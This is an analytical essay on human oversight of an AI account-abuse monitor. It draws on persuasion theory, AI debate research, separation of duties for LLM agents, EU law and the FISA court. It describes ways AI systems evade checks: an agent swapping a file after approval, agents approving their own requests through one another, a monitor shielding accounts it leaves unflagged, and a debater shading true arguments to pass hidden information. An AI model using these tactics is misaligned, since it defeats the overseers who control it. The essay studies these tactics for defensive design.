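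In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, a prosecutor gets 60% of defendants convicted although only 30% are guilty. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence lawyer who wants every defendant acquitted. On his own, the defence lawyer would investigate nothing, since a judge who learns nothing acquits everyone. When the two lawyers compete, the judge learns the truth about every defendant and convicts only the guilty 30%. This is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side would gain by changing its own investigation.

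The suspension example has the same numbers. If a reviewer wants every account left open and has access to the same facts as the monitor, suspensions fall from 600 to 300, and all 300 suspended accounts are abusive.

The contest is zero-sum, because every suspension the supplier gains is one the reviewer loses. Either side can reveal everything, and the other then cannot make the officer uncertain again. The supplier can therefore guarantee at least 300 suspensions, and the reviewer can hold the total to at most 300. Neither will accept a worse result than full disclosure would give it, so the total must be exactly 300.

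Showing that these are the right 300 takes a further step. Suppose the monitor keeps its old test and flags 300 abusive accounts and 300 innocent ones. The reviewer can respond by proving that one flagged account is abusive. Only 299 of the remaining 599 are abusive, so each is now slightly less than 50% likely to be abusive, and the officer suspends only the proven abuser instead of all 600 accounts.

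The supplier can use the same trick. If the officer were left with 100 accounts that were each 40% likely to be abusive, she would suspend none. The monitor could then clear 20 of the innocent ones, which would raise the probability for the other 80 to 50%, and she would suspend all 80. Whenever she is still unsure about a group of accounts, one side or the other can gain by revealing more, so only full disclosure leaves neither side with a better move. She learns the truth because each adviser has to account for the other's reply, even if neither is fair-minded.

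The reviewer in this example saw the monitor's flags and built on them, but *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) shows that the result usually holds even if the two sides investigate independently. For a yes-or-no decision, it also holds when their stakes are unequal, as long as they prefer different outcomes. If their aims are only nearly opposed, the decision-maker still learns nearly everything. Ravindran and Cui conclude that someone who can add one more adviser should choose the one who disagrees most with those she already has.

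*Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) tested this with people in a laboratory. Adding a second sender increased both the information revealed and the receiver's earnings, but receivers still got somewhat less than full information.

### Reviewers who share the monitor's aims

Whether a reviewer opposes the monitor can depend on the case. A reviewer paid to keep accounts open will look hard for mistakes in an alert about an innocent shopkeeper. But if someone has tuned the monitor to protect a fraud ring, the monitor won't flag the ring's accounts, and the reviewer has no incentive to report them to the officer. Reviewing alerts therefore does little to catch abusive accounts that the monitor passes over. The company would need a second reviewer who gains by finding them.

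Opponents may also have an interest in common. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine a trial in which the only question is whether the CIA obtained a terrorist's confession lawfully or by torture. The lawyers want different verdicts, but neither wants terrorist groups to learn about the agency's methods. If both care moderately about secrecy, in one equilibrium the judge remains uncertain, ending up either 25% or 75% sure that the confession was lawful.

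The monitor's supplier and the reviewer's supplier might similarly both want to hide their detection methods from fraudsters. In an equivalent outcome for the 1,000 accounts, the officer would think each of 900 accounts had a 25% chance of being abusive and each of the other 100 had a 75% chance. She would suspend the 100, including 25 innocent ones, and leave 225 abusive accounts open. This is better than the 300 wrongful suspensions she would make with the monitor supplier's flags alone, but it is far from the full disclosure that completely opposed interests would produce.

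Two advisers can also make a deal. Suppose the supplier earns $10 for each suspension and the reviewer earns $4 for each account it keeps open. The supplier could pay the reviewer $5 for each of the 300 innocent accounts it says nothing about, and both would be better off. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) points out that senders whose aims match perfectly are almost the same as a single sender.

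Often the company won't know whether its advisers are biased. Gradwohl and colleagues give the example of a policymaker considering a policy with an even chance of being harmful. Each of two experts has a small chance of sharing his aims, and otherwise wants the policy adopted whatever its effects. If that chance is 10%, listening to one expert leads to the right decision 55% of the time. Listening to both raises this only to 59.5%, because 81% of the time both are biased.

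The policymaker does much better if he first sees the rule by which each expert will report, and then listens to only one of them. In every equilibrium, he then always makes the right decision. An expert who offers a vague rule risks losing him to a rival with a slightly more informative one, so the experts compete until their rules hide nothing relevant to his decision. A company could try something similar by having two suppliers commit to their monitors' reporting rules and then choosing one monitor. However, the result depends on the rules being binding, and it fails if both experts are certain to be biased.

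### Reviewers who cannot see enough

Equal access to the facts is probably the hardest condition to meet in practice. A reviewer who can clear half of the innocent customers may make no difference if the monitor's supplier knows which ones. Suppose 350 of the 700 innocent customers have a long payment history, and the reviewer can prove only that those customers are innocent. The monitor can then flag the 300 abusive accounts and 300 innocent customers without that history, and the officer again suspends 600 accounts, as she would without the reviewer. If the reviewer could clear 500 innocent customers, only 200 would remain for the monitor to flag alongside the abusive accounts, and suspensions would fall to 500.

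*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that the effect of competition is ambiguous and depends on what information each sender can provide. Ravindran and Cui find that if the senders have only a very limited set of tests, adding an opponent can reduce what the receiver learns.

*Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies advisers who each see only their own case and compete to be chosen. In account review, one monitor might read payments and another messages, with each nominating an account to an officer who has time to investigate only one. Suppose each nominee independently has a 50% chance of deserving investigation. If both monitors report honestly and the officer breaks ties with a coin, each gets its nominee investigated 37.5% of the time. If one monitor instead vouches for its nominee every time while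 the other stays honest, its rate rises to 50%, because the officer will choose its nominee whenever the other monitor admits to having nothing. Each monitor therefore has an incentive to stop reporting honestly, even though they are rivals.

Teja and colleagues prove that the receiver can restore it by committing in advance to a less abrupt decision rule. The officer could announce that she will investigate a nominee with a probability that rises in proportion to the evidence. Under one such rule, a monitor that always vouches for its nominee gets that nominee investigated half the time when the other monitor has nothing, and a quarter of the time when the other monitor has a deserving case. That averages 37.5%, so the monitor gains nothing by exaggerating. The officer must keep to the rule even when it means dropping a case she would rather pursue.

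### Judges who cannot follow both sides

Milgrom and Roberts found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that when advisers can hide evidence but not fake it, a judge who knows which facts matter and what each adviser wants may not need an opposing adviser. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between advisers is not generally enough to protect her, though it helps more when their interests are sufficiently opposed.

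This makes opposition most valuable to the duty officer when she knows little. She may not think to ask how old an account is, but a reviewer who wants the account left open will tell her if its age counts in the customer's favour. She still has to recognise that the age matters, and the extra facts will not help her much if she can't tell a strong reply from a weak one.

### Debate between AI systems

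Researchers who work on AI debate try to make the judge's part as small as possible. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 so that people could supervise AI systems on problems too hard to judge directly. Two AI systems argue over an answer and repeatedly break the dispute into smaller ones, until they disagree about something a person can settle.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a large software change. One AI system writes the change, and a second claims that a particular function gives a wrong result. The first defends the function line by line, the second disputes a single line, and eventually they disagree only about which version of a software library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. A dispute can shrink quickly this way. If a monitor's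 case against an account has 1,000 steps and the reviewer says in each round which half contains the mistake, ten rounds are enough to narrow the dispute to one step.

The method fails if the reviewer can't find the mistake. Suppose the monitor argues that an account belongs to a fraud ring and supports this with 50 links between transfers, each of which looks plausible. The reviewer has good reason to think the conclusion is false, and therefore that at least one link is wrong, but can't work out which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments. An approach from 2024 avoids the problem by requiring the debaters to write out the entire argument in a form that people can check, but the debate can then no longer concentrate on one small part.

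In the prover-estimator protocol, the monitor is the prover and breaks its claim into smaller ones. The reviewer is the estimator and gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, instead of having to find the faulty one. The monitor must then challenge the probability of one claim as too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim alone. If the monitor cannot find a wrong probability, the reviewer wins.

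In the fraud-ring case, the reviewer might give each of the 50 links a 98% chance of being sound. If the links are independent, the chance that all 50 are sound is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The reviewer can therefore cast doubt on the conclusion without finding a flaw in any link. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing.

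The protocol can also reject correct arguments. If each link really had a 99.9% chance of being sound, the chance for all 50 would be about 95%, so the conclusion depends on a difference of less than two percentage points in each estimate. The protocol guarantees success to an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. (The 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability.) Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard rejecting a fragile argument as the safe choice. That suits the shopkeeper, but in account review it may also let a fraudster continue.

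The proofs model human judgment as an oracle that the protocol queries on small questions. They do not cover an officer who has stopped reading carefully, or one who distrusts everything the reviewer says.

### Experiments with debate

Most experiments on debate have used a reading test. The debaters can read a long story, and the judge, who cannot, has to choose between two answers to a question about it. In an early attempt in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that seeing short arguments for both answers did not make people more accurate. Longer exchanges worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues. Judges were right 84% of the time when people argued both sides, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

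In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. Debate also did better than a single AI adviser. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks that year, including mathematics and programming, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate again did better than an adviser whose side the researchers picked at random. But it reliably improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters could read something the judge could not.

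Private Safety Processing resembles a reading test in this respect, since the officer sees a signal but not the conversation behind it. A reviewer with access to the conversation could quote the lines that favour the customer, but this would give up some of the privacy the system protects. The evidence for adding a debate is weaker where the officer can already read everything.

More recent work has tested debate on disputed public questions instead of stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 after hearing from one AI adviser or from two that disagreed. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% over the single adviser. The gain was about 15% for people who began with mainstream views and about 5% for sceptics. An officer who already distrusts a certain kind of customer may likewise gain less from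 hearing the other side.

These comparisons probably overstate how much review would add to an ordinary alert. The single adviser in the reading test was wrong half the time, whereas a good monitor might be wrong about one flagged account in 20. For the other 19, a reviewer can only confirm the alert or confuse the officer, so almost all the benefit would go to the one innocent customer. The debaters were also weaker than the AI systems that out-argued champion debaters in 2026, so the accuracy figures may not hold for current models.

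### Models that make the same mistakes

The easiest way to build a reviewer is to give a second copy of the monitor's model different instructions. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 100 of 700 innocent accounts, and the reviewer on its own would misjudge 10% of the 700, or 70 accounts. If the reviewer's errors were independent of the monitor's, it would miss about ten of the monitor's 100 mistakes. But if 60 of its 70 errors fell on accounts the monitor also got wrong, it would miss 60. A test of the reviewer alone would show a 10% error rate in both cases.

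Models from different suppliers often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

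The company should therefore test a reviewer on the monitor's past mistakes, such as suspensions that customers overturned on appeal, as well as on a general sample. It could also give the reviewer evidence the monitor didn't have, for instance by letting it ask the customer a question. Two models that read the same misleading record may both draw the wrong conclusion, and a customer's explanation that the shared card belongs to his brother could correct them.

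### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Organisations have long appointed devil's advocates, who argue against a plan whether or not they believe their own arguments. Schwenk (1990) combined the results of experiments on the practice in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*. People made better decisions when they received an expert's recommendation with a formal critique than when they received the recommendation alone. This comparison is the most relevant one for the duty officer, who would otherwise have only the alert.

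A critic who believes her objections appears to help more than one who is playing a role. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of role-playing critic, and the sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of them. A related study by Nemeth and others that year, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, suggests that a devil's advocate can backfire by leading people to think of further reasons for the view they already held. These results are consistent with Schwenk's, because a role-playing critic can be less useful than a sincere dissenter and still be better than no critic.

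Because the officer knows that the AI reviewer has been instructed to oppose every alert, she can learn from the evidence it cites but not from the fact that it objects. If the reviewer instead forms its own opinion and objects only when it disagrees, she can also learn from whether it objects.

Suppose the monitor refers 1,000 accounts and is wrong about 50. The independent reviewer might object to 40 of those mistakes and to 38 of the correct referrals. At ten minutes a case, the officer could examine all 78 disputed accounts in 13 hours. A devil's advocate would object to all 1,000, which would take her 167 hours to examine. But with the independent reviewer she would miss the ten mistakes that the reviewer also made, and a devil's advocate might have exposed some of them. The company could have the devil's advocate argue against the referral in every case where the consequences would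 be severe, and use the independent reviewer to sort the rest.

### Outside lawyers in the surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may spy on people it suspects of working for foreign powers. The suspect doesn't know about the case and has no lawyer in court, so for decades the judges usually heard only the government. In 2015 Congress required the court to keep a list of at least five outside experts, mostly lawyers with security clearances, whom it could call on to argue the other side or explain a technical question. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate.

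The court makes only a few such appointments in a typical year, though it receives hundreds of applications. It hears only the government's side on ordinary applications, so the outside lawyers have had most of their influence on general rules. In 2015 one of them objected to the FBI's practice of searching intercepted messages for information about Americans, but the court upheld the practice. In 2018 outside lawyers challenged the FBI's procedures for such searches, and the court found them inadequate, partly because the FBI was not recording which searches concerned Americans. An appeals court agreed on that point in 2019, and the FBI had to change its procedures.

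The 2018 case shows that an appointed opponent can win against a powerful agency even in secret proceedings. But the court largely decides when it needs one, and this arrangement would work badly for the duty officer. She would ask for a reviewer only when she doubted an alert, so persuasive alerts would go unreviewed. The company could instead require a review by rule, for example for every suspension of a business account, and also review a random sample of other cases. The outside lawyers also depend on the court and the government for access to secret material, so they don't fully meet the condition of equal access. And because they mostly argue about the law, they offer little protection against a false statement of fact in an ordinary application.

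### A second persuader

A reviewer adds a second influence channel, because it can select, frame and order facts as easily as the monitor can. Both are trying to persuade the officer, and AI persuaders tend to be most effective when they make many claims, so she might face dozens of claims from each about one account. She might then follow whichever adviser writes better, or give up and rely on her first impression.

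Supporters of debate reply that a second adviser makes her task easier. Instead of having to discover for herself what is missing from the alert, she only has to compare what the two advisers say, and each has a reason to point out the other's errors. The experiment by Khan and colleagues supports this. When they selected debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, the judges became more accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill helps the side with the truth more than the other side.

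This reply concerns the verdict on the question under debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, examine what else a debater can convey while winning honestly. A debater can usually win with any of several true arguments, and can choose among them for some other purpose. For example, a monitor might correctly prove that a series of accounts are fraudulent and, whenever several facts would serve equally well, cite the one that mentions a certain honest shop. The officer would make the right decision each time but gradually become suspicious of the shop.

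Holland and colleagues measured this effect in a mathematical model of debate as the amount of information the transcript carries about a question nobody asked. A debater could shade its statements slightly without reducing its chance of winning. Each round revealed little, but the total could grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, they let the opponent check for small deviations that persist over several rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the verifier more work.

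The comparison is also fair only if the two sides are about equally skilled. A company might use the same model for both roles to ensure this, but then the reviewer would tend to share the monitor's blind spots. If it used two different models, it would have to check that the one that writes better doesn't win regardless of the facts. It could take accounts whose status it already knows, have the models argue each case twice, swapping roles the second time, and show the two versions to different officers. If officers suspended 15% of the innocent accounts when one model argued for suspension and 35% when the other did, the 20-point difference would come from which model argued for suspension, since the accounts were the same.

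## Separating detection from authorization

Only the duty officer can authorize a suspension, however well the monitor and the reviewer argue. This division limits the harm a dishonest monitor can do, provided the officer really makes the decision.

### Separation of duties and two-person rules

Accountants have long divided work so that nobody can both commit a fraud and conceal it. David Clark and David Wilson brought this idea, which they called separation of duty, into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In their example of a company purchase, one employee authorizes the order, a second records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorizes the payment. An employee who did all four jobs could pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrived. With four people doing them, comparing the records would reveal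 the missing delivery. Separation of duty fails if the employees collude, so Clark and Wilson suggested assigning the jobs at random, so that conspirators could not count on working together.

A two-person rule requires two people to approve the same critical step. In an American Minuteman launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the locks are too far apart for one person to reach both. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended a similar arrangement for computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). If a system requires keys held by two people, an attacker who deceives or bribes one of them still can't get in.

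The purchasing clerks have an advantage over the missile officers because each clerk knows something different, while the missile officers both read the same order. The clerk in the warehouse knows whether a box arrived, even if the invoice is wrong. A duty officer who reads only the alert is in a worse position than any of them, since everything she knows about the account comes from the monitor she is supposed to check.

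### An architecture for AI agents

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies the principle to AI agents that run commands on a computer. The AI agent, called the planner, proposes an action. A policy gate, an ordinary program with 17 rules, allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor carries out only what the gate has approved, and an auditor regularly reviews the log. The agent cannot alter the gate, the rules or the log.

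In an early version, the gate checked only the agent's description of a file, so the agent could get approval, swap in another file and run that instead. Testing led to a change in the design, and an approval now covers the file's exact contents and works only once. If the gate refers an action to a person who doesn't answer in time, the system treats the silence as a refusal, whereas a rule that automatically suspends accounts when the duty officer doesn't reply treats it as approval.

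Jing tested the design on 313 cases, including 117 workable attempts to get a forbidden action past the rules.

| Arrangement | Forbidden actions that got through |
|---|---|
| The agent runs commands directly | 98.3% |
| A simple program checks each command | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% |

The last drop comes from the sandbox, a set of operating-system limits on which files the agent's commands can change. The complete design also blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). In a separate test, Jing only instructed three language models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous, and they let through 94.7% of the attempts to get round the rules. The results come from a single-author preprint and tests on one computer, and Jing partly simulated the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attempts against the real sandbox, 7.6% succeeded, though not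 the ones the simulation had predicted.

In the main figures, Jing also counts every request for human approval as granted. The figures therefore measure how much the design achieves when the approver agrees to everything, not whether a real person would refuse. Jing lists the human approver as an unmeasured weakness because people "are persuadable". Replacing the human approver with another AI agent may not help. According to an industry analysis Jing cites, agents can route requests through one another and in effect approve their own.

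Fixed rules are harder to write for account review. Deleting a protected file is always wrong, so a program can block it without considering the agent's reasons. Suspending an account is only sometimes wrong, and the command looks the same either way. The company could still program the executor to refuse more than 50 suspensions an hour, or any suspension of a hospital's account, but someone has to judge the rest.

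### What separation bounds

The most certain benefit is that the monitor cannot suspend an account alone. If an attacker took it over and made it flag all 50,000 accounts, each would stay open until the officer approved its suspension. At ten minutes a case, she would get through 48 in an eight-hour shift, and she would probably notice that something was wrong long before the end. The monitor can still shield an account from suspension, because it doesn't need her approval to leave the account unflagged.

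The officer can also choose her own standard of proof. With a 50% threshold, she suspends up to 600 of the 1,000 referred accounts when the supplier designs the monitor's test to produce as many suspensions as possible. Suppose she announces that she will suspend an account only if abuse is at least 80% likely. The monitor can flag the 300 abusive accounts and *m* innocent ones as long as

300 / (300 + *m*) ≥ 0.8,

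so *m* can be at most 75. In general, with a threshold of *t*, the supplier can get at most 300/*t* suspensions.

| Threshold | Most suspensions the supplier can get | Wrongful suspensions among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 300 |
| 80% | 375 | 75 |
| 90% | 333 | 33 |

The stricter standard helps the officer even if she thinks a wrongful suspension is no worse than a missed abuser. She makes 75 mistakes instead of 300, because the supplier has to make its flags more accurate to get any suspensions. But this works only if she keeps to the standard. If the supplier expects her to give in and suspend an account that is 60% likely to be abusive, it has no reason to improve the flags.

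A high threshold leaves more abusers active when the evidence is limited. Suppose an honest monitor can prove that 200 accounts are abusive but can only narrow the other 100 abusers down to a group of 140 accounts. Each account in that group is about 71% likely to be abusive. At a 50% threshold, the officer suspends all 340 accounts, 40 of them wrongly. At 80%, she suspends only the 200 proven accounts, and the other 100 abusers stay active.

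The supplier may also stop looking for evidence if the standard is too hard to meet. *Whose Bias?* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2021) models an investigator who wants a conviction, pays for evidence and must disclose all of it. In one version, the investigator continues until the evidence either meets the decision-maker's threshold or falls so far short that continuing isn't worth the cost. The results below for the 1,000 accounts assume that the supplier gives up on an account once it is 40 percentage points below the officer's threshold.

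| Threshold | Suspensions | Wrongful suspensions | Abusers left alone | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| 60% | 250 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| 70% or more | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

With a threshold of 70%, the supplier doesn't investigate, because an account with a 30% chance of being abusive starts 40 points short. An officer who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad does best here with a threshold of 60%. An innocent customer would want it higher. Jain and Whitmeyer prove that a decision-maker who is too ready to believe in guilt always makes innocent suspects worse off, since her bias has the same effect as a lower threshold. A slight bias in the investigator can hurt them, but it can also help them by leading her to collect too little evidence for a conviction.

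### Formal and real authority

The officer's threshold protects customers only if she can tell how likely abuse is. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole examined this kind of dependence in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In their model, a manager and a subordinate want to choose a project, and some of the possible projects would be disastrous. With effort, either of them may find out which projects are good. If the manager finds out, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate does, she accepts his proposal as long as their interests are reasonably close, because choosing blindly would be worse. Let *E* be the probability that the manager becomes informed and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. He then has real authority in a share

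(1 − *E*) × *e*

of cases, although she has the right to overrule him in all of them.

Suppose the duty officer has 40 hours a month for 1,000 referrals. At ten minutes each she can investigate 240, so *E* is 0.24. If the monitor always has a recommendation, *e* is 1, and the monitor has real authority over the other 760 accounts. Her 80% standard does little to protect those accounts, because she can only compare it with a probability that the monitor or its supplier gives her. A supplier that falsely told her 90% of flags were correct could get all 1,000 accounts suspended, as in the earlier example of a false rule. The ceiling of 375 applies only if she knows the true rule or has her own evidence.

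Aghion and Tirole thought this loss of control could also have advantages. A subordinate who expects the manager to accept his proposals has more reason to work on them, and a manager who investigates everything may discourage him, so it can help if the manager is too busy to interfere often. This incentive doesn't apply to the monitor itself, but its supplier might spend less on improving it if the officer redid all its work. The argument also depends on how closely the subordinate's interests match the manager's, and a supplier paid for each suspension has different interests from an officer who wants to protect innocent customers.

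### Scores that count as decisions

The same distinction arises in European law, where Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. A company cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee sign each decision because, as the World Economic Forum article explains, regulators do not accept a token review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the machine and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

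In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which one company calculated a credit score and another made the lending decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells these estimates to banks. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret, and argued that the banks made the decisions.

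The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. The judges were also concerned about a gap in the law's protection, because the bank was responsible for the decision but only the agency could explain the score, and the agency claimed it had made no decision.

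In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked for real authority. If the duty officer almost always follows an outside supplier's monitor, a court applying the ruling might find that the supplier was making the decisions. But the judges did not specify how much reliance counts as "strongly", and an approval rate alone would not settle the question. The ruling also does not forbid such scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions under conditions such as the person's explicit consent, and then usually gives the person the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

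Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The provider must also help these people stay aware of automation bias. When a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A recital adds that one of the two may be the person operating the system.

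Most high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and the later one covers AI in products, such as machinery, that other EU safety laws regulate. The duty officer's monitor would probably fall outside the list, so her company would have to adopt these safeguards voluntarily.

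The World Economic Forum article points out that such laws can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that she will know when to.

### Warrants from the surveillance court

Courts have separated detection from authorization for centuries by making investigators ask a judge for a warrant. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a useful comparison because its judges normally hear only one side (Congressional Research Service, 2024), as the duty officer does. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts recorded no appointments of outside advocates for the court in 2023.

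Judging by its approval figures, the court looks like a rubber stamp. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a table kept by an American privacy group, lists about 15,200 applications through 2002 and no rejections, though a note mentions a 1997 application that the court declined to approve as written. Even in 2025, the court approved all 250 of the government's final applications for electronic surveillance and changed only eight of the orders (Department of Justice, 2026).

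A second count for the same year starts from draft applications and shows many more objections. The government must send the court a draft at least a week before it wants a decision, and it often changes or withdraws the draft after hearing the judge's concerns. By this count, the court received 257 proposals for electronic surveillance or physical searches. It granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, partly denied 15 and fully denied three. The judges therefore objected to 39% of the proposals at least in part, but hardly any of these objections appear in the figures for final applications. A company that counted only the duty officer's formal rejections could miss her influence in the same way, if the supplier dropped weak cases after talking to her informally.

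These objections show that the judges read what the government gave them, but not that it was accurate. To keep errors out of the applications, the FBI's Woods Procedures require staff to document the support for every factual claim (Klehm and Kurup, 2021, *Justice Department IG Releases Audit of FISA Procedures*). The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reviewed 29 applications to monitor people in the United States and found breaches of the procedures in all of them. For four applications, the FBI could not find the original file of supporting documents.

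The Justice Department then told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications. It considered four of them material, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The Inspector General found more than 200 other claims without adequate support in the files, though the FBI later located support for them elsewhere. After a wider review of more than 7,000 applications, The Washington Times (2021) reported that at least 183 had missing, destroyed or incomplete files.

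The seriousness of the errors is disputed. FBI and Department of Justice officials told the court that many were typos or similarly small mistakes, and the department judged only about 2% of the 209 to be material. But WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications* reports that an earlier investigation had found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. A judge who reads a coherent application has no way to notice a relevant fact that the FBI left out. The inspectors could check the applications because they had access to the FBI's files.

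In an ordinary criminal case, the defendant can also expose such errors later. He can read the search warrant application and get a hearing if he can show signs that it contains deliberate or reckless falsehoods. Kwoka, in *The Procedural Exceptionalism of National Security Secrecy*, explains why this rarely works for secret surveillance. Congress allowed courts to show defendants the application when the court needs disclosure to judge whether the surveillance was legal, but no court had done so on that ground before 2014. That year a trial judge in Chicago ordered the government to show an application to defence lawyers with security clearances, but an appeals court reviewed the secret material itself and reversed the order. The defendant objected that nobody can point out false statements in a document he has not seen.

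The shopkeeper would have the same difficulty if the company kept the alert about him secret.

### Petrov's refusal

People sometimes reject an alarm even under great pressure. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet centre that received warnings from satellites. Shortly after midnight, the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov couldn't order a counterattack. His job was to report warnings to his superiors, and he told them this one was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

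Petrov later gave several reasons: he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed a launch. Only the radars gave separate evidence about that night, but his general knowledge also helped. Suppose he had thought that an attack had a 1 in 10,000 chance on any one night and that the system gave a false alarm on one night in 100. Even if the system never missed a real attack, an alarm would then have meant only about a 1% chance of one. Petrov was less confident than this that the alarm was false, and later called his decision a 50-50 guess at best.

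The account officer's general knowledge protects her customers less, because nothing about an ordinary alert is as implausible as a nuclear attack with five missiles. About 30% of the accounts referred to her are abusive, so she needs only moderately strong evidence to think abuse is more likely than not.

The incident shows that a person can overrule a machine, but not that most people would. It is famous because Petrov was right. He believed that his colleagues, career soldiers trained to follow orders, would probably have reported an attack. His superiors did not reward him, and they reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date during the alarm. A report of an attack might not have led to war, since the Soviet leaders might have waited for the radars. An organisation that relied on officers like Petrov would need to know how many it had, and it could find out only by testing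 its officers with false alarms.

### The value of a second approver

The AI Act's two-person rule is based on the idea that a second person will catch some of the mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose an approver catches a bad recommendation 30% of the time, so that 70% get past her. If a second approver works independently and is equally good, the share that gets past both is

0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.

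But if the second approver sees that a colleague has already approved the suspension, he may check less carefully. If he then catches only 10%, the share is

0.7 × 0.9 = 63%.

The second approver now stops seven bad recommendations out of every 100, instead of 21, for what may be nearly the same salary. The first approver may also relax because she knows that someone will check her work. If each relied on the other and caught only 15% of the bad recommendations they reviewed, about 72% would get through, slightly more than with one attentive approver.

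Two careful people can also fail because they have the same information. Suppose that 60 of every 100 bad recommendations contain no visible flaw, because the monitor has left out the fact that would reveal the mistake. Each approver catches three-quarters of the other 40, which is again 30% overall. The second approver also catches three-quarters of the ten visible flaws that the first one missed, leaving an average of 2.5. About 63% of bad recommendations therefore get through, even though neither approver influenced the other. Adding ten more approvers would not reduce this below 60%.

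Extra approvers also reject some correct recommendations. If two approvers each wrongly reject 5% of them, and either can block a suspension, together they will block almost 10%. If each approver catches 30% of bad recommendations, it would take seven independent approvers to let fewer than 10% through, and those seven would block about 30% of the correct ones.

The FBI's experience is consistent with this. Supervisors and a judge had to approve its applications, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General still found errors and called for more rigorous supervisory review. The duty officer's company could make a second approver more useful by having him read the account's records before he saw the alert or her decision.

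### Conditions for a real decision

A separate authorizer therefore needs independent information, such as records the monitor did not select, and time to use it. If the officer divides 40 hours equally among 1,000 referrals, she has 2.4 minutes for each, but a thorough review takes ten. She would do better to review 240 thoroughly, provided the other 760 accounts stay open in the meantime. The company could let the monitor freeze large transfers for one hour while she looked at urgent cases. This would give the monitor some power to act alone, but the freeze would end automatically unless she extended it.

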